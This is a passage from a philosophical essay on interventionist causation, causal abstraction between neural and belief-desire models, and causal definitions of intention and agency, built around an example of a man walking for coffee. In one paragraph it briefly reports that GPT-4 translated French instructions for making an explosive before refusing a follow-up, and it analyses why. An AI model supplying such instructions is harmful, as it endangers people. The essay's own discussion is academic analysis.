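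Eronen also says that a belief might not cause everything that its physical base causes, which would answer Baumgartner directly. But this requires him to assume that some changes to the brain are impossible in some circumstances. If every firing pattern is possible, the belief counts as a cause of the twitch, because the revised definition requires only one intervention that works. The same is true of anything else the three neurons affect, since at least two patterns must differ in their effects on it. If those two patterns also differ in B, changing one to the other is the intervention we need. If they have the same value of B, any pattern with the other value must differ in its effect from at least one of them, and we can switch between those two instead.

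So Baumgartner seems to be right about the definition, at least when nothing restricts how the neurons can change. But Eronen is right that there is a related empirical question about whether all the ways of changing a belief have the same effect on behaviour. He accepts that once we know this and the rest of the causal structure, no further experiment could show whether the belief is "really" a cause. It is then unclear whether there is anything left to disagree about except the word "cause".

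### One model or two

Both sides have so far put the belief and the neurons into a single causal model. This is strange, because a causal model is supposed to let us work out what happens when we set its variables in any combination. One combination here is that all three neurons fire and B = 0. We can't work out what Jim would do then, because there is no such situation: three firing neurons just are a case of believing that there is coffee.

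In a chapter of *Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, eds., 2024), the philosopher Brad Weslake turns this into a rule. Variables belong in the same model only if it is possible to set them independently, so a belief cannot share a model with a set of brain variables that fixes its value. He then amends the definition of an intervention so that an intervention on the belief has to avoid only those other causes of the walk that could appear in a model with the belief. This blocks Baumgartner's argument at premise 4, because we no longer need to control for the brain state as a rival cause.

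This leaves two models, one containing the neurons and Jim's movements and the other containing B, D and A. We can set the variables independently within each model, and supervenience is a relation between the models instead of an equation inside one of them. Weslake's rule doesn't make everything a cause. If Jim had a soul whose beliefs did not supervene on his brain, those beliefs could share a model with his neurons. If the neurons were enough to determine where he went, the beliefs would make no difference to where he went.

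Vera Hoffmann-Kolss, in the same volume, shows what can go wrong if we keep a single model and rely on the exception for supervenience. In her example, a woman takes a useless pill with a large glass of water, and the water cures her headache. To discover that the pill is useless, we have to hold the water fixed. But we can define a new variable that is 1 if she takes both the pill and the water or neither of them, and 0 otherwise. This variable and the water together determine whether she took the pill. The pill therefore supervenes on a set that includes the water, so the exception applies, we no longer have to control for the water, and the pill counts as a cure. Hoffmann-Kolss also shows that slightly more complicated variables get around the obvious bans on contrived ones like this.

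She also points out that banning mixed models is not enough. Woodward's original definition requires an intervention to be independent of other causes whether or not they are in the model, so leaving the neurons out would not stop them from excluding the belief as a cause. Weslake's amendment solves this problem, but she thinks it requires a substantive further commitment. The length of a pendulum fixes its period through the laws of physics. If that sort of necessity kept two variables out of the same model, length could not be a cause of period, which is absurd. Weslake therefore needs a stronger kind of necessity that holds between brains and beliefs but not between a pendulum's length and its period. This commitment seems reasonable, because we can imagine gravity being weaker but not three firing neurons of which fewer than two are firing.

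Biologists and social scientists often want to combine variables from several levels in one model, and Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) offer a way to do this in *Factored Space Models*. They first show why the usual causal graphs, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, can't do it. For example, a later quantity might equal the average of a list of numbers plus some random noise. Once you know either the list or the average, learning the other doesn't help you predict the later quantity. By the rules for reading causal graphs, any graph that showed this would also imply that knowing both the list and the average doesn't help you predict the later quantity, which is false. Jim's neurons, his belief and his walk can be related in the same way.

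Their alternative starts from independent sources of randomness and treats every variable, at any level, as a function of them. A variable's history is the smallest set of sources that fixes its value, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. If Jim's three neurons are the sources, neuron 1's history contains only neuron 1, while B's history contains all three. The complete state of the three neurons has the same history as B, so neither counts as coming before the other. This seems right for a belief and the brain state that realises it.

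Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent whatever the probabilities of each source's values. They hope the theory will help people understand agents through the intentional stance. But the theory covers which variables depend on which, and doesn't define what happens when someone sets B to 0, so it doesn't yet replace the comparison of two causal models.

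### What is left to settle

Interventionism can also count too many things as causes. Many philosophers think that beliefs have wide content, so that what Jim believes depends partly on his surroundings. Weslake argues that such a belief can still be a cause, because if we hold the surroundings fixed and change the brain, the belief changes and the behaviour may too. But the same reasoning applies to a calculator. What its internal states mean depends on its circuits and on how people interpret its symbols. If we hold the interpretation fixed and change the circuits, both the meaning and the output may change. Yet the meaning surely doesn't cause the output, because the calculator would display the same digits however people read them.

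We can't reject every case of this kind. A match needs air to light, although only the oxygen in the air matters, and we can change whether there is air by changing the oxygen while holding the other gases fixed. It still seems fine to call the air a cause. Weslake concludes that interventionists still need to explain why beliefs are like the air and not like the meaning of the calculator's states.

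Interventionism also doesn't determine which brain states count as which belief. In the three-neuron example, "at least two neurons fire" and "neuron 1 fires" both describe causes of Jim's walk by Woodward's definition, but the definition doesn't establish which of them, if either, is the belief that there is coffee in the kitchen. Eronen's other requirements would favour the one that predicts more of what Jim does and that we can detect in more ways, but we would still need a way to identify the candidates.

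Finally, a belief can meet Woodward's definition even if the coffee model is wrong, as with brain state n2. B causes A if changing B changes A in at least one situation. The coffee model is correct only if it gives the right result for all four combinations of B and D, and for every brain state that counts as each combination. Testing this requires an explicit map from Jim's neurons to his beliefs and desires.

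## When one causal model abstracts another

Suppose six neurons control Jim's trips to the kitchen. As before, he believes there is coffee when at least two of the neurons n1, n2 and n3 fire. He wants coffee when at least one of the neurons d1 and d2 fires. When he has both the belief and the desire, a motor neuron, m, fires and sends him to the kitchen. These six neurons are the low-level model, L. The coffee model, with its equation A = B AND D, is the high-level model, H.

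Two functions connect the models. The state map, τ (tau), takes a state of the neurons and gives values for B, D and A. For example, the pattern (1, 0, 1) in the belief neurons gives B = 1. The intervention map, ω (omega), translates an intervention on the neurons into one on the coffee model. If a surgeon puts the belief neurons into the pattern (0, 0, 1), ω translates this into setting B to 0.

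Let Run(M) stand for the values that the variables of a model M take once we have worked through its equations. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, the central condition is that for every allowed low-level intervention i,

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

The left side describes what the changed brain does in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, and the right side is what the coffee model predicts.

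Suppose Jim starts with his belief neurons at (1, 0, 1) and his desire neurons at (0, 1), so he is about to go to the kitchen. The table compares the two sides for six interventions.

| Intervention on the neurons | m | Mapped up: B, D, A | Intervention on the coffee model | Its result: B, D, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | None | 1, 1, 1 |
| Set n1, n2, n3 to 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Set B to 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
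| Set n1, n2, n3 to 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Set B to 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Set d1, d2 to 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Set D to 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Set n1, n2, n3 to 0, 1, 0 and d1, d2 to 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Set B to 0 and D to 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Set m to 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Set A to 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The surgeon can leave the belief neurons alone or put them into any of eight patterns, which makes nine options. She has five options for the desire neurons and three for the motor neuron, so there are 135 interventions to check in all, which ω maps to 27 interventions on the coffee model. One argument covers them all. If she sets m herself, both models take the value she chose. If she doesn't, m depends only on whether at least two belief neurons and at least one desire neuron are firing. B and D record exactly these facts, so the two sides must agree.

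The 135 combinations do not include changing a single belief neuron. Whether switching on n1 gives Jim the belief depends on the other two neurons, so no intervention in the coffee model matches switching on n1 alone. Beckers and Halpern describe the same problem in an election model that sorts 99 voters into three groups and records only each group's total. No intervention on the totals clearly corresponds to changing how one person votes.

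### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

The loosest standard definition is the exact transformation, from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues' *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Their models are probabilistic, so the two sides of the condition must give the same probability distribution. The definition also places two requirements on ω.

First, every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention. If the coffee model allows us to set B to 0, there must be something a surgeon could do to Jim's neurons that amounts to this. Second, ω must preserve order, which means that if one low-level intervention merely adds to another, the same must be true of their high-level counterparts. Suppose a high-level variable is the sum of two neurons, one of which is always on. If a surgeon silences the other neuron, the sum is 1, so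 we might describe this as setting the sum to 1. If she then silences both, we would describe it as setting the sum to 0. This violates the order condition, because the second intervention adds to the first at the low level but replaces it at the high level.

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of an exact transformation is far too permissive, and they tighten it in four steps, each of which excludes some strange models of Jim's mind.

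They first object that a suitable choice of probabilities can hide almost any difference between two models. Suppose the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and Jim's brain is always in the same state. Then any other model that is always in one state is an exact transformation of his brain, because τ can map everything to that state. This includes a model in which Jim believes that the kitchen is on fire and wants to put it out. Requiring a *uniform transformation*, which has to work for every probability distribution over the low-level starting conditions, excludes this model.

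Uniform transformations still leave us free to choose a misleading ω. Suppose that Jim's belief has no influence on where he goes. Whenever a colleague gives him the belief that there is coffee, she also moves him to the kitchen, and whenever she removes the belief, she moves him back. If these are the only allowed interventions, and ω maps "set the belief and move Jim" to "set the belief", then a model in which the belief causes the trip gives the right answer every time.

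Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. Under their rule, a low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one if both leave open exactly the same high-level states. Setting the belief and moving Jim does not correspond to setting the belief alone, because the first leaves open one combination of belief and location and the second leaves open two. They also require that some low-level state corresponds to each high-level state. Otherwise we could add a guardian angel to the coffee model who is always on duty, and make any claim we like about what Jim would do if the angel were off duty. They call a uniform transformation that meets both requirements an *abstraction*.

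An abstraction may still allow only a few interventions. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model is a 100-by-100 grid of pixels, and the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts constrain each other and we can only set them together. The belief that there is coffee and the belief that there is fresh coffee also constrain each other. An abstraction could include both beliefs but only allow us to set them as a pair, so we might not learn from it what either belief does by itself. A *strong abstraction* must allow every intervention on the high-level variables, including setting each one alone.

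Finally, a *constructive abstraction* requires each high-level variable to summarise its own separate group of low-level variables, although some low-level variables may belong to no group. The same neuron therefore cannot count towards both Jim's belief that there is coffee and his desire for it. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive if they meet a few minor technical conditions. If so, this requirement excludes few strong abstractions, but it makes the definition much easier to use.

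*Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that we can build any such grouping from three operations. First, we drop the variables we want to ignore, such as a neuron that only makes Jim's eyelid twitch. Next, we merge each group of remaining variables into one, so that n1, n2 and n3 become a single variable with eight values. Finally, we merge values, so that four of the eight become B = 1 and the other four B = 0. These operations don't guarantee a good causal model, so we still have to check the result.

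Strictly speaking, the coffee model is not a strong abstraction of the six neurons on Beckers and Halpern's definition, because of how they derive ω. They discuss a similar case from physics, in which the low-level model gives an object's speed, height and mass, and the high-level model gives its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass to another positive value changes the energies, but every combination of energies is still possible, just as it is with no intervention, so their rule counts the change as doing nothing. Switching on n1 likewise leaves every state of the coffee model possible, so it also counts as doing nothing, although it sometimes gives Jim the belief.

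Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only interventions that set whole groups of low-level variables. On their definition, the coffee model is a constructive abstraction of the circuit. This seems the better definition for our purposes, because we want to know what happens when Jim's belief changes, and not every disturbance to a neuron counts as changing it. But it means a constructive abstraction may not help at all to predict the effects of a stray electrode.

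Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring most of these definitions into one mathematical framework, but they report still no consensus about which definition suits which situation. They also propose a stricter version of constructive abstraction, in which each high-level equation must match some part of the low-level model. The coffee circuit meets this standard because the motor neuron alone implements A = B AND D. It is an open question how often more realistic examples would meet it.

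### A neuron that counts twice

Now suppose that the motor neuron gives n1 twice as much weight as the other belief neurons. It fires if Jim wants coffee and

2·n1 + n2 + n3 ≥ 3.

We keep the same τ, so Jim still counts as believing that there is coffee when at least two of the three neurons fire. The pattern (1, 1, 1) gives a total of 4, and (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) each give 3. But (0, 1, 1), which also counts as believing, gives only 2, and Jim stays in his chair. The four patterns that count as not believing give at most 2, so the model still predicts those correctly.

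A single failure violates the condition. If the surgeon sets the belief neurons to (0, 1, 1) while Jim wants coffee, the brain gives B = 1, D = 1 and A = 0, whereas the coffee model gives A = 1. If she sets B to 1 by picking one of its four realisers at random, Jim goes to the kitchen 75% of the time.

This is because the three neurons are interchangeable under τ but not in their effects on the motor neuron. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a related result about averages. If one group of neurons drives another through linear effects, and each neuron in the first group has the same total effect on the second group, then the averages of the two groups form a causal model.

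We can make the coffee model exact again by redefining B as

n1 AND (n2 OR n3).

Only the three patterns that send Jim to the kitchen now count as believing, so A = B AND D always holds. But B is now a different variable, and as with the earlier repair, it may mispredict what Jim tells visitors, for example if he tells them there is coffee whenever at least two of the three belief neurons fire.

No other way of dividing the eight patterns into two groups would do better. Three of the patterns make Jim both say that there is coffee and, when he wants some, go to get it. One makes him only say it, and four make him do neither. A single variable needs three values to distinguish these outcomes. We could add a middle value for "says it but does not act on it", although everyday talk about beliefs has no obvious name for this state.

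We could also leave τ undefined for (0, 1, 1), since *Causal Abstraction* allows this for some low-level states. We would then say that Jim, in this state, neither believes nor fails to believe that there is coffee. The coffee model would be exact for the remaining states, but it could not predict what Jim does in this one.

That might not matter if his brain never got into that state by itself. Lorenz and Tull describe a weaker condition, interchange abstraction, which covers only the values that a group of neurons takes in response to some actual input. For example, we might record Jim's belief neurons while he looks at a full pot, then impose the same pattern on them while he looks at an empty one. If seeing or hearing about coffee always switches on n1, the pattern (0, 1, 1) never comes up and the coffee model passes. Researchers often use this condition because they cannot test every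 setting of the neurons. But they cannot use it to predict what would happen if something new, such as a drug, produced a pattern that no ordinary input does.

### Ambiguous interventions

With the weighted motor neuron, the effect of setting B to 1 depends on how we do it. Spirtes and Scheines discuss this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using total cholesterol as an example. Total cholesterol combines HDL cholesterol, which protects against heart disease, and LDL cholesterol, which causes it. In their simplified example, each kind is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high.

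If the high one is HDL, a person has a 10% chance of heart disease. If it is LDL, the chance is 80%. About 48% of the example's whole population has heart disease. A diet that sets total cholesterol to medium could therefore greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk, and we can't tell which from total cholesterol alone. Spirtes and Scheines call this kind of manipulation ambiguous.

They suggest that it would be honest to give both figures or just say "can't tell". A randomised trial would instead produce a single figure, and would not show that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given a very different result. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, some real diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, while others found that it led to less. They conclude that the model with only total cholesterol is not an exact transformation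 of the model with LDL and HDL.

Experiments on Jim could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that showing him a full pot puts his belief neurons into the pattern (1, 1, 0), while telling him about it puts them into (0, 1, 1). A researcher who shows him the pot will find that the belief always sends him to the kitchen when he wants coffee, while one who tells him about it will find that the belief has no effect. Both could run large, randomised experiments without discovering why their results differ.

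Spirtes and Scheines also change the numbers so that the chance of heart disease is 30% whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on a second disease, which depends on HDL alone. Similarly, setting B to 1 has a definite effect on what Jim tells visitors but not on where he walks. So whether an intervention on a belief is ambiguous depends on which of its effects we care about.

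Spirtes and Scheines note that a common assumption in causal inference, called faithfulness, excludes such definite effects. The two chances of heart disease have to be exactly equal, and faithfulness rules out independence that arises from a numerical coincidence. This is sensible for cholesterol but less so for beliefs, because different realisers of a belief could have the same effects for a good reason. If an animal went to find food that it had seen but not food that it had smelled, it would miss a lot of meals, and learning would probably correct this. But learning can only correct differences that come up, so we have less reason to expect the same effects in unfamiliar situations.

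### How wrong the model is

One pattern in eight seems a weak reason to reject the coffee model. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, and they define several ways to measure the error. Each starts with a distance between high-level states, which researchers must choose according to what they care about. For Jim, we can let the distance be 1 if the coffee model is wrong about whether he goes to the kitchen and 0 if it is right. Someone who only cared about what Jim tells visitors would choose a different distance and find no error.

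The strictest measure takes the worst case over all allowed interventions and all starting conditions. Setting the belief neurons to (0, 1, 1) and the desire neurons to (1, 1) gives an error of 1, the largest possible, so by this measure the coffee model is as bad as one that is wrong about every trip. Averaging over starting conditions doesn't lower the error if we still take the worst low-level intervention, because that intervention sets the belief and the desire whatever state Jim was in before.

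A more forgiving measure also averages over the different ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, so we need to know how likely each way is. If all eight patterns are equally likely at the start, and the four realisers are equally likely when someone sets B to 1, the largest error for any high-level intervention is 0.25, because Jim stays in his chair in 25% of the cases in which he has the belief and the desire. If (0, 1, 1) made up only 1% of the cases in which he had the belief, however he came to have it, the error would be at most 0.01.

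Beckers and colleagues justify this kind of average with the example of heating a room to 70°F. In principle, someone could reach that average by making one corner extremely hot and freezing the rest. People ignore this possibility when they turn up the thermostat because a heater with a fan is very unlikely to produce it. Similarly, Jane can ignore a strange realiser of Jim's belief if none of the usual ways of informing him about coffee produces it.

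The right measure depends on what we use the model for. Jane wants to know where Jim will probably be at eleven o'clock, so the average suits her. A swindler who could profit from the gap between what Jim says and what he does would look for ways to produce the pattern (0, 1, 1), so anyone trying to protect Jim should care about the worst case. But the worst case over every physically possible brain state is not very informative, because there will always be some poison or blow to the head after which Jim's beliefs and desires no longer predict what he does. So even a worst-case measure needs a sensible list of allowed interventions.

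The average has a weakness too, because it can change when the brain does not. If Jim's office starts announcing fresh coffee over a loudspeaker, he may hear about coffee much more often than he sees it. The coffee model's average error could then rise from almost nothing to nearly 1, although every neuron is still wired as it was.

Small errors in a model of the brain can also become large errors about beliefs. Suppose the coffee model is an exact abstraction of a simplified brain model, which differs slightly from the real brain. Beckers and colleagues show that the high-level model's error can be larger than the low-level model's, by a factor that depends partly on τ. For instance, if a belief depends on whether at least 500,000 of a million neurons are firing, a mistake about one neuron can change B from 0 to 1.

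### Translation and implementation

Constructive abstraction assumes that we can sort neurons into separate groups, one for each belief or desire. A brain might not be so tidy. *Causal Abstraction* contains a small circuit that computes the same function as the coffee model, but mixes its two inputs together in the middle. We can adapt it to Jim. Let x1 be 1 if he has seen a full pot, and let x2 be 1 if he has had no coffee today. The two middle units are

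y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2
y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20°, because the circuit stores its inputs in a coordinate system whose axes are tilted by 20°. The output unit fires only if

1.28·y1 + 0.60·y2 = 2,

which happens exactly when both inputs are 1.

Jim's belief is spread across both middle units. Suppose he wants coffee but thinks there is none, so that y1 = 0.34 and y2 = 0.94. If he wanted coffee and thought there was some, y1 would be 1.28. But if we set y1 to 1.28 and leave y2 alone, their sum is about 2.2 and the output unit doesn't fire. To give Jim the belief without changing his desire, we have to raise y1 by 0.94 and lower y2 by 0.34 at the same time.

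The problem disappears if we rotate the axes back and define

B = 0.94·y1 − 0.34·y2
D = 0.34·y1 + 0.94·y2.

This is a translation. It loses no information, because we can calculate y1 and y2 from B and D. It only changes which quantities we treat as variables, and therefore which interventions count as simple. After the translation, B and D are variables that we can set independently, and the output unit computes B AND D.

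Some translations are much less natural. Geiger and colleagues return to their logic circuit, which has a gate for each pair of inputs and a final gate that compares the results. In a second circuit, they replace the gate for the last two inputs with a unit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. One can work out the missing gate's output from this answer and the first gate's value, so a reversible translation turns the second circuit into the first.

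But suppose we want to hold the first gate at 0 in the translated circuit without changing the check on the last two inputs. In the second circuit, we have to set the first gate to 0 and rewire the other unit so that it outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs differ. This is an intervention on a single variable only in a loose sense.

Geiger and colleagues combine the two ideas. A high-level model H is an *abstraction-under-translation* of L if H is a constructive abstraction of the model we get by translating L in a permitted way. They propose that a system, such as a brain, implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a causal model of that system.

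An advantage of the proposal is that it requires the system to give the right result under interventions as well as in normal running, so a lucky match between a list of brain states and a list of program states is not enough. It also allows for systems whose parts each do several jobs. The operations that correspond to setting B and D behave like ordinary interventions, even if they are complicated at the level of neurons. We can set B and D in either order with the same result, and if we set B twice, only the second setting counts.

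But whether a system implements a model depends on which translations we permit. If we permit only rotations and other linear maps, the tilted circuit implements the coffee model but many stranger systems do not. If we permit every reversible translation, a theorem about neural networks shows that the definition counts far too many systems as implementations. Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to accept even very permissive versions as an account of implementation. They argue that the feeling that a system "doesn't really" implement an algorithm comes from our ideas about good explanations, and that a system can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behavior well. This keeps the definition simple, but learning that Jim's brain implements the coffee model may then tell us little until we know how complicated the translation was.

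Even an exact implementation with a simple translation would not show that a system has beliefs. Suppose a lamp is wired to two switches in series, so that it lights only when both are on. If we call the switches B and D, the lamp implements A = B AND D exactly, but it has no beliefs or desires. To distinguish Jim from a lamp, a model would need to include much more of what people ordinarily assume about beliefs and desires, such as how evidence changes them and how they combine with one another.

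## Belief-desire psychology written as a causal model

The coffee model has three two-valued variables and only one nontrivial equation. Real beliefs come in degrees, change with what people see, and include beliefs about what their own actions will do. To ask whether a brain implements belief-desire psychology, we first have to choose a causal model of it. Researchers have proposed several, and they disagree about where the beliefs and desires are, and even whether there are any.

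### Jim's model and Jane's model

Causal models can play two roles here, which are easy to confuse. Jim has a causal model of his office. Its variables are the pot, the room he is in and whether he has coffee, and according to it, he will get coffee if he goes to the kitchen while the pot is full. Jane has a causal model of Jim, such as the coffee model. Jim's model is part of what he believes, and Jane's model represents his believing it as the value of a variable.

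The same words can therefore describe different interventions. Setting the pot to "empty" in Jim's model gives what Jim would expect to happen if the pot were empty, while setting B to 0 in Jane's model gives what Jim would do if he stopped believing there was coffee in the pot, whether or not there was any.

An agent's own causal model can differ from an accurate one when the agent is wrong about the world. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a well-known philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but he is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. An accurate model represents the uncle and the pedestrian as one variable, while Louis's model represents them as two, and he wants only the uncle dead. The accurate model shows that Louis killed his uncle, but we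 need Louis's model to see that he did not do so intentionally.

The question about abstraction is whether Jane's model is a good abstraction of Jim. Whether Jim's model is a good abstraction of the office is a separate question, since Jane's model of him could be perfect even if he were hopelessly wrong about the office.

### The graph that people seem to use

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presents a much richer version of Jane's model. The variables are the state of the world, the agent's location, what the agent sees, how strongly it believes in each possible state of the world, how much it would enjoy each outcome, and what it does. The state of the world and the agent's location determine what the agent sees. What it sees changes its beliefs, and its beliefs and desires together determine its action.

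Two equations do most of the work. The first is Bayes' rule. If b(y) is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state y, then after an observation o from location x,

new b(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) · old b(y),

where ∝ means that we then rescale the beliefs so that they add up to 1. Suppose Jim thinks it equally likely that the pot is full or empty. He then smells coffee, which he would do 80% of the time with a full pot and 20% of the time with an empty one. The two products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so his new degree of belief in a full pot is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

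The second equation gives the action. The agent works out the expected value Q of each option and chooses each with probability proportional to exp(βQ). A higher β makes the agent pick the best option more reliably. If Jim values coffee at 10 and the walk at −2, going to the kitchen has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and staying has a value of 0. With β = 0.5, he goes about 95% of the time.

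To intervene on his desire, we change what coffee is worth to him and leave his beliefs alone. If we set that value to 0, going is worth −2 and he goes only about 27% of the time. If we instead make him certain about the pot, let coffee be worth either 10 or 0, and make β very large, the model reduces to A = B AND D, so the coffee model is a limiting case of this one.

The richer model also explains why it is hard to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour. Imagine a second Jim who thinks the pot is only 40% likely to be full, but to whom coffee is worth 20. Going would again be worth 6, so the two Jims would behave alike until something changed. Suppose we assure both of them that there is a full pot in another building, and the longer walk subtracts 15 from the value of going. The first Jim now goes about 8% of the time and the second about 92%.

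Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one spot from the student's office. After each animation, the participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had thought was parked behind the building.

In a typical case, the student can see the Korean truck but walks past it, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. When Baker and colleagues tested a scenario like this in 2017, participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which was not on campus. The model gives the same answer because no other combination of beliefs and desires makes the detour sensible.

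The 2011 experiment also tested two simpler models. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, so the student never has a reason to look behind the building. In the other, the student starts with a belief but never updates it, so the model cannot explain the change of direction. The full model matched people's ratings substantially better than either.

This is good evidence about Jane, but very little evidence about Jim. People attributed beliefs to the "student" even though it was a coloured shape on a screen, with no neurons for the model to be an abstraction of. Still, the graph gives us definite variables to look for in a brain.

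### What an action is for

The graph shows an action's causes but doesn't directly identify its purpose. When Jim goes to the kitchen, he gets coffee and makes a floorboard creak. He expects both, but he goes only for the coffee.

Ward and colleagues define this difference using a causal influence model, which has three kinds of variable. Chance variables have ordinary equations. Utility variables record how well things go for the agent. Decision variables have no equation, because the agent is free to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do given what the agent can observe. We assume the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

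Their definition of intention starts from a simple idea. Jim intends to cause an outcome by going to the kitchen if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some alternative would be at least as good for him. For a policy π, an alternative π′ and a set of outcomes Y, the main condition is

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it.

Suppose the pot is certainly full, so going is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to Jim and staying is worth 0. If somebody guarantees him his coffee by bringing it to his desk, staying is worth 10, so he would stay. This means he went in order to get coffee. If somebody guarantees that the floorboard will creak, staying is still worth 0 and he would still go, so he didn't go in order to make it creak.

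A second condition is that Y must not contain anything unnecessary. Without it, "getting coffee and making the floorboard creak" would also pass the test. The condition also handles people who act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, look good and pay less tax, and who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. If each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 5, giving is worth 4. Keeping her money would be worth only 3 if she got one benefit without donating, but 6 if she got any two. Each benefit therefore belongs to a smallest set that would make giving unnecessary, and each counts as intended. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, belongs to no such set, so it does not count as intended.

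Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed an earlier definition in 2018. It says that an agent intends an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no other possible outcome of that variable would be better for it. Ward and colleagues illustrate two faults in this definition with a video-recommendation algorithm whose goal is to keep people watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which it can do nothing to bring about. The 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends this outcome because it is the best one. It also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend people to watch while they are awake, although it chose the videos for that reason.

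Ward and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing an outcome only in particular circumstances, and by requiring that the set of circumstances also contain nothing unnecessary. This excludes cases where the user would have fallen asleep whichever video was chosen. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes according to its own model of the world.

All of this requires us to know the agent's beliefs and utilities. The paper therefore gives a second, behavioural definition, which replaces the comparison of utilities with an experiment in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. Putting a coffee machine on Jim's desk was a test of this kind. If he stops walking to the kitchen, he had been going there for the coffee. The two definitions agree if the agent responds optimally to every possible intervention and changes its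 policy only when it gains by doing so, but few real agents meet these conditions.

The experiment can also go wrong by changing more than the outcome. In one test, the language model GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made it clear for the first time what the instructions were for, which would be a change in belief. Or it may have made harmlessness matter more relative to helpfulness, which would be a change in desire. Both explanations are more plausible than the naive reading that GPT-4 had wanted to teach him and stopped when there was no longer any need. The experiment with the witness and the red hat also changed more than the outcome.

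### Changing what actions do

In an influence model, intervening on a desire may not change what the agent does. Suppose Jim has already settled on the policy of going to the kitchen. The action leads to coffee, and the coffee leads to utility. If we now set the utility of coffee to 0, Jim still goes to the kitchen and gets coffee, because utility comes at the end of the chain. To change where he goes, we have to change the utility before he chooses his policy, but the graph has no arrow to represent this.

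*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds the missing arrows by giving every variable a second variable, its mechanism, which records how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An arrow from another mechanism to the policy means that the agent would choose differently if that part of the world worked differently.

Their example is a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it should go right. If we change the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns about it, it should go left. If we instead keep the cheese probability at 0.9 but make the ice so slippery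 that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, it should also try to go left, because it will then probably slide right.

So the policy depends on both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. If we made the cheese equally easy to get from every square, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues use tests like this to discover which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They prove that the method finds the right answer under certain assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally and finds out about each change.

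They therefore define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it isn't an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. They use the same example against an earlier proposal to identify agents by how well a goal compresses their behaviour. Like Dennett's real patterns, that test depends only on a system's actual behaviour, and the rock behaves exactly as a water-stopping agent would.

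Still, the mouse's graph doesn't separate its desires from the facts. Suppose the cheese stays on the right with probability 0.9, but the mouse comes to dislike cheese and gets its utility from avoiding it. Going to the right would then succeed with probability 0.1, just as if the cheese had moved. Both changes affect how utility depends on position in the same way, so they are the same intervention on the same mechanism. The graph also has no variable for what the mouse believes about the cheese, because the method assumes that the mouse finds out when the cheese has moved. To predict what a deceived mouse would do, we need something more like Baker's graph.

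Another of their examples is a common design for learning systems, in which a component called the critic rates the available actions and another, called the actor, picks the one with the highest rating. The critic learns to make its ratings match the reward that follows. At this level of description, there are two agents. The actor wants a high rating and the critic wants to be accurate, so neither wants reward. But if we leave out the ratings and describe only the actions and their results, there is one agent, and it wants reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. If Jim's brain works at all like this, he might want coffee even though no part of him does.

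### The circle between an action and its effect

There seems to be something circular about acting for a reason. Jim goes to the kitchen because he will get coffee there, and he will get coffee because he goes. If P is 1 when the pot is full and C is 1 when Jim gets coffee, we might write

A = C and C = A AND P.

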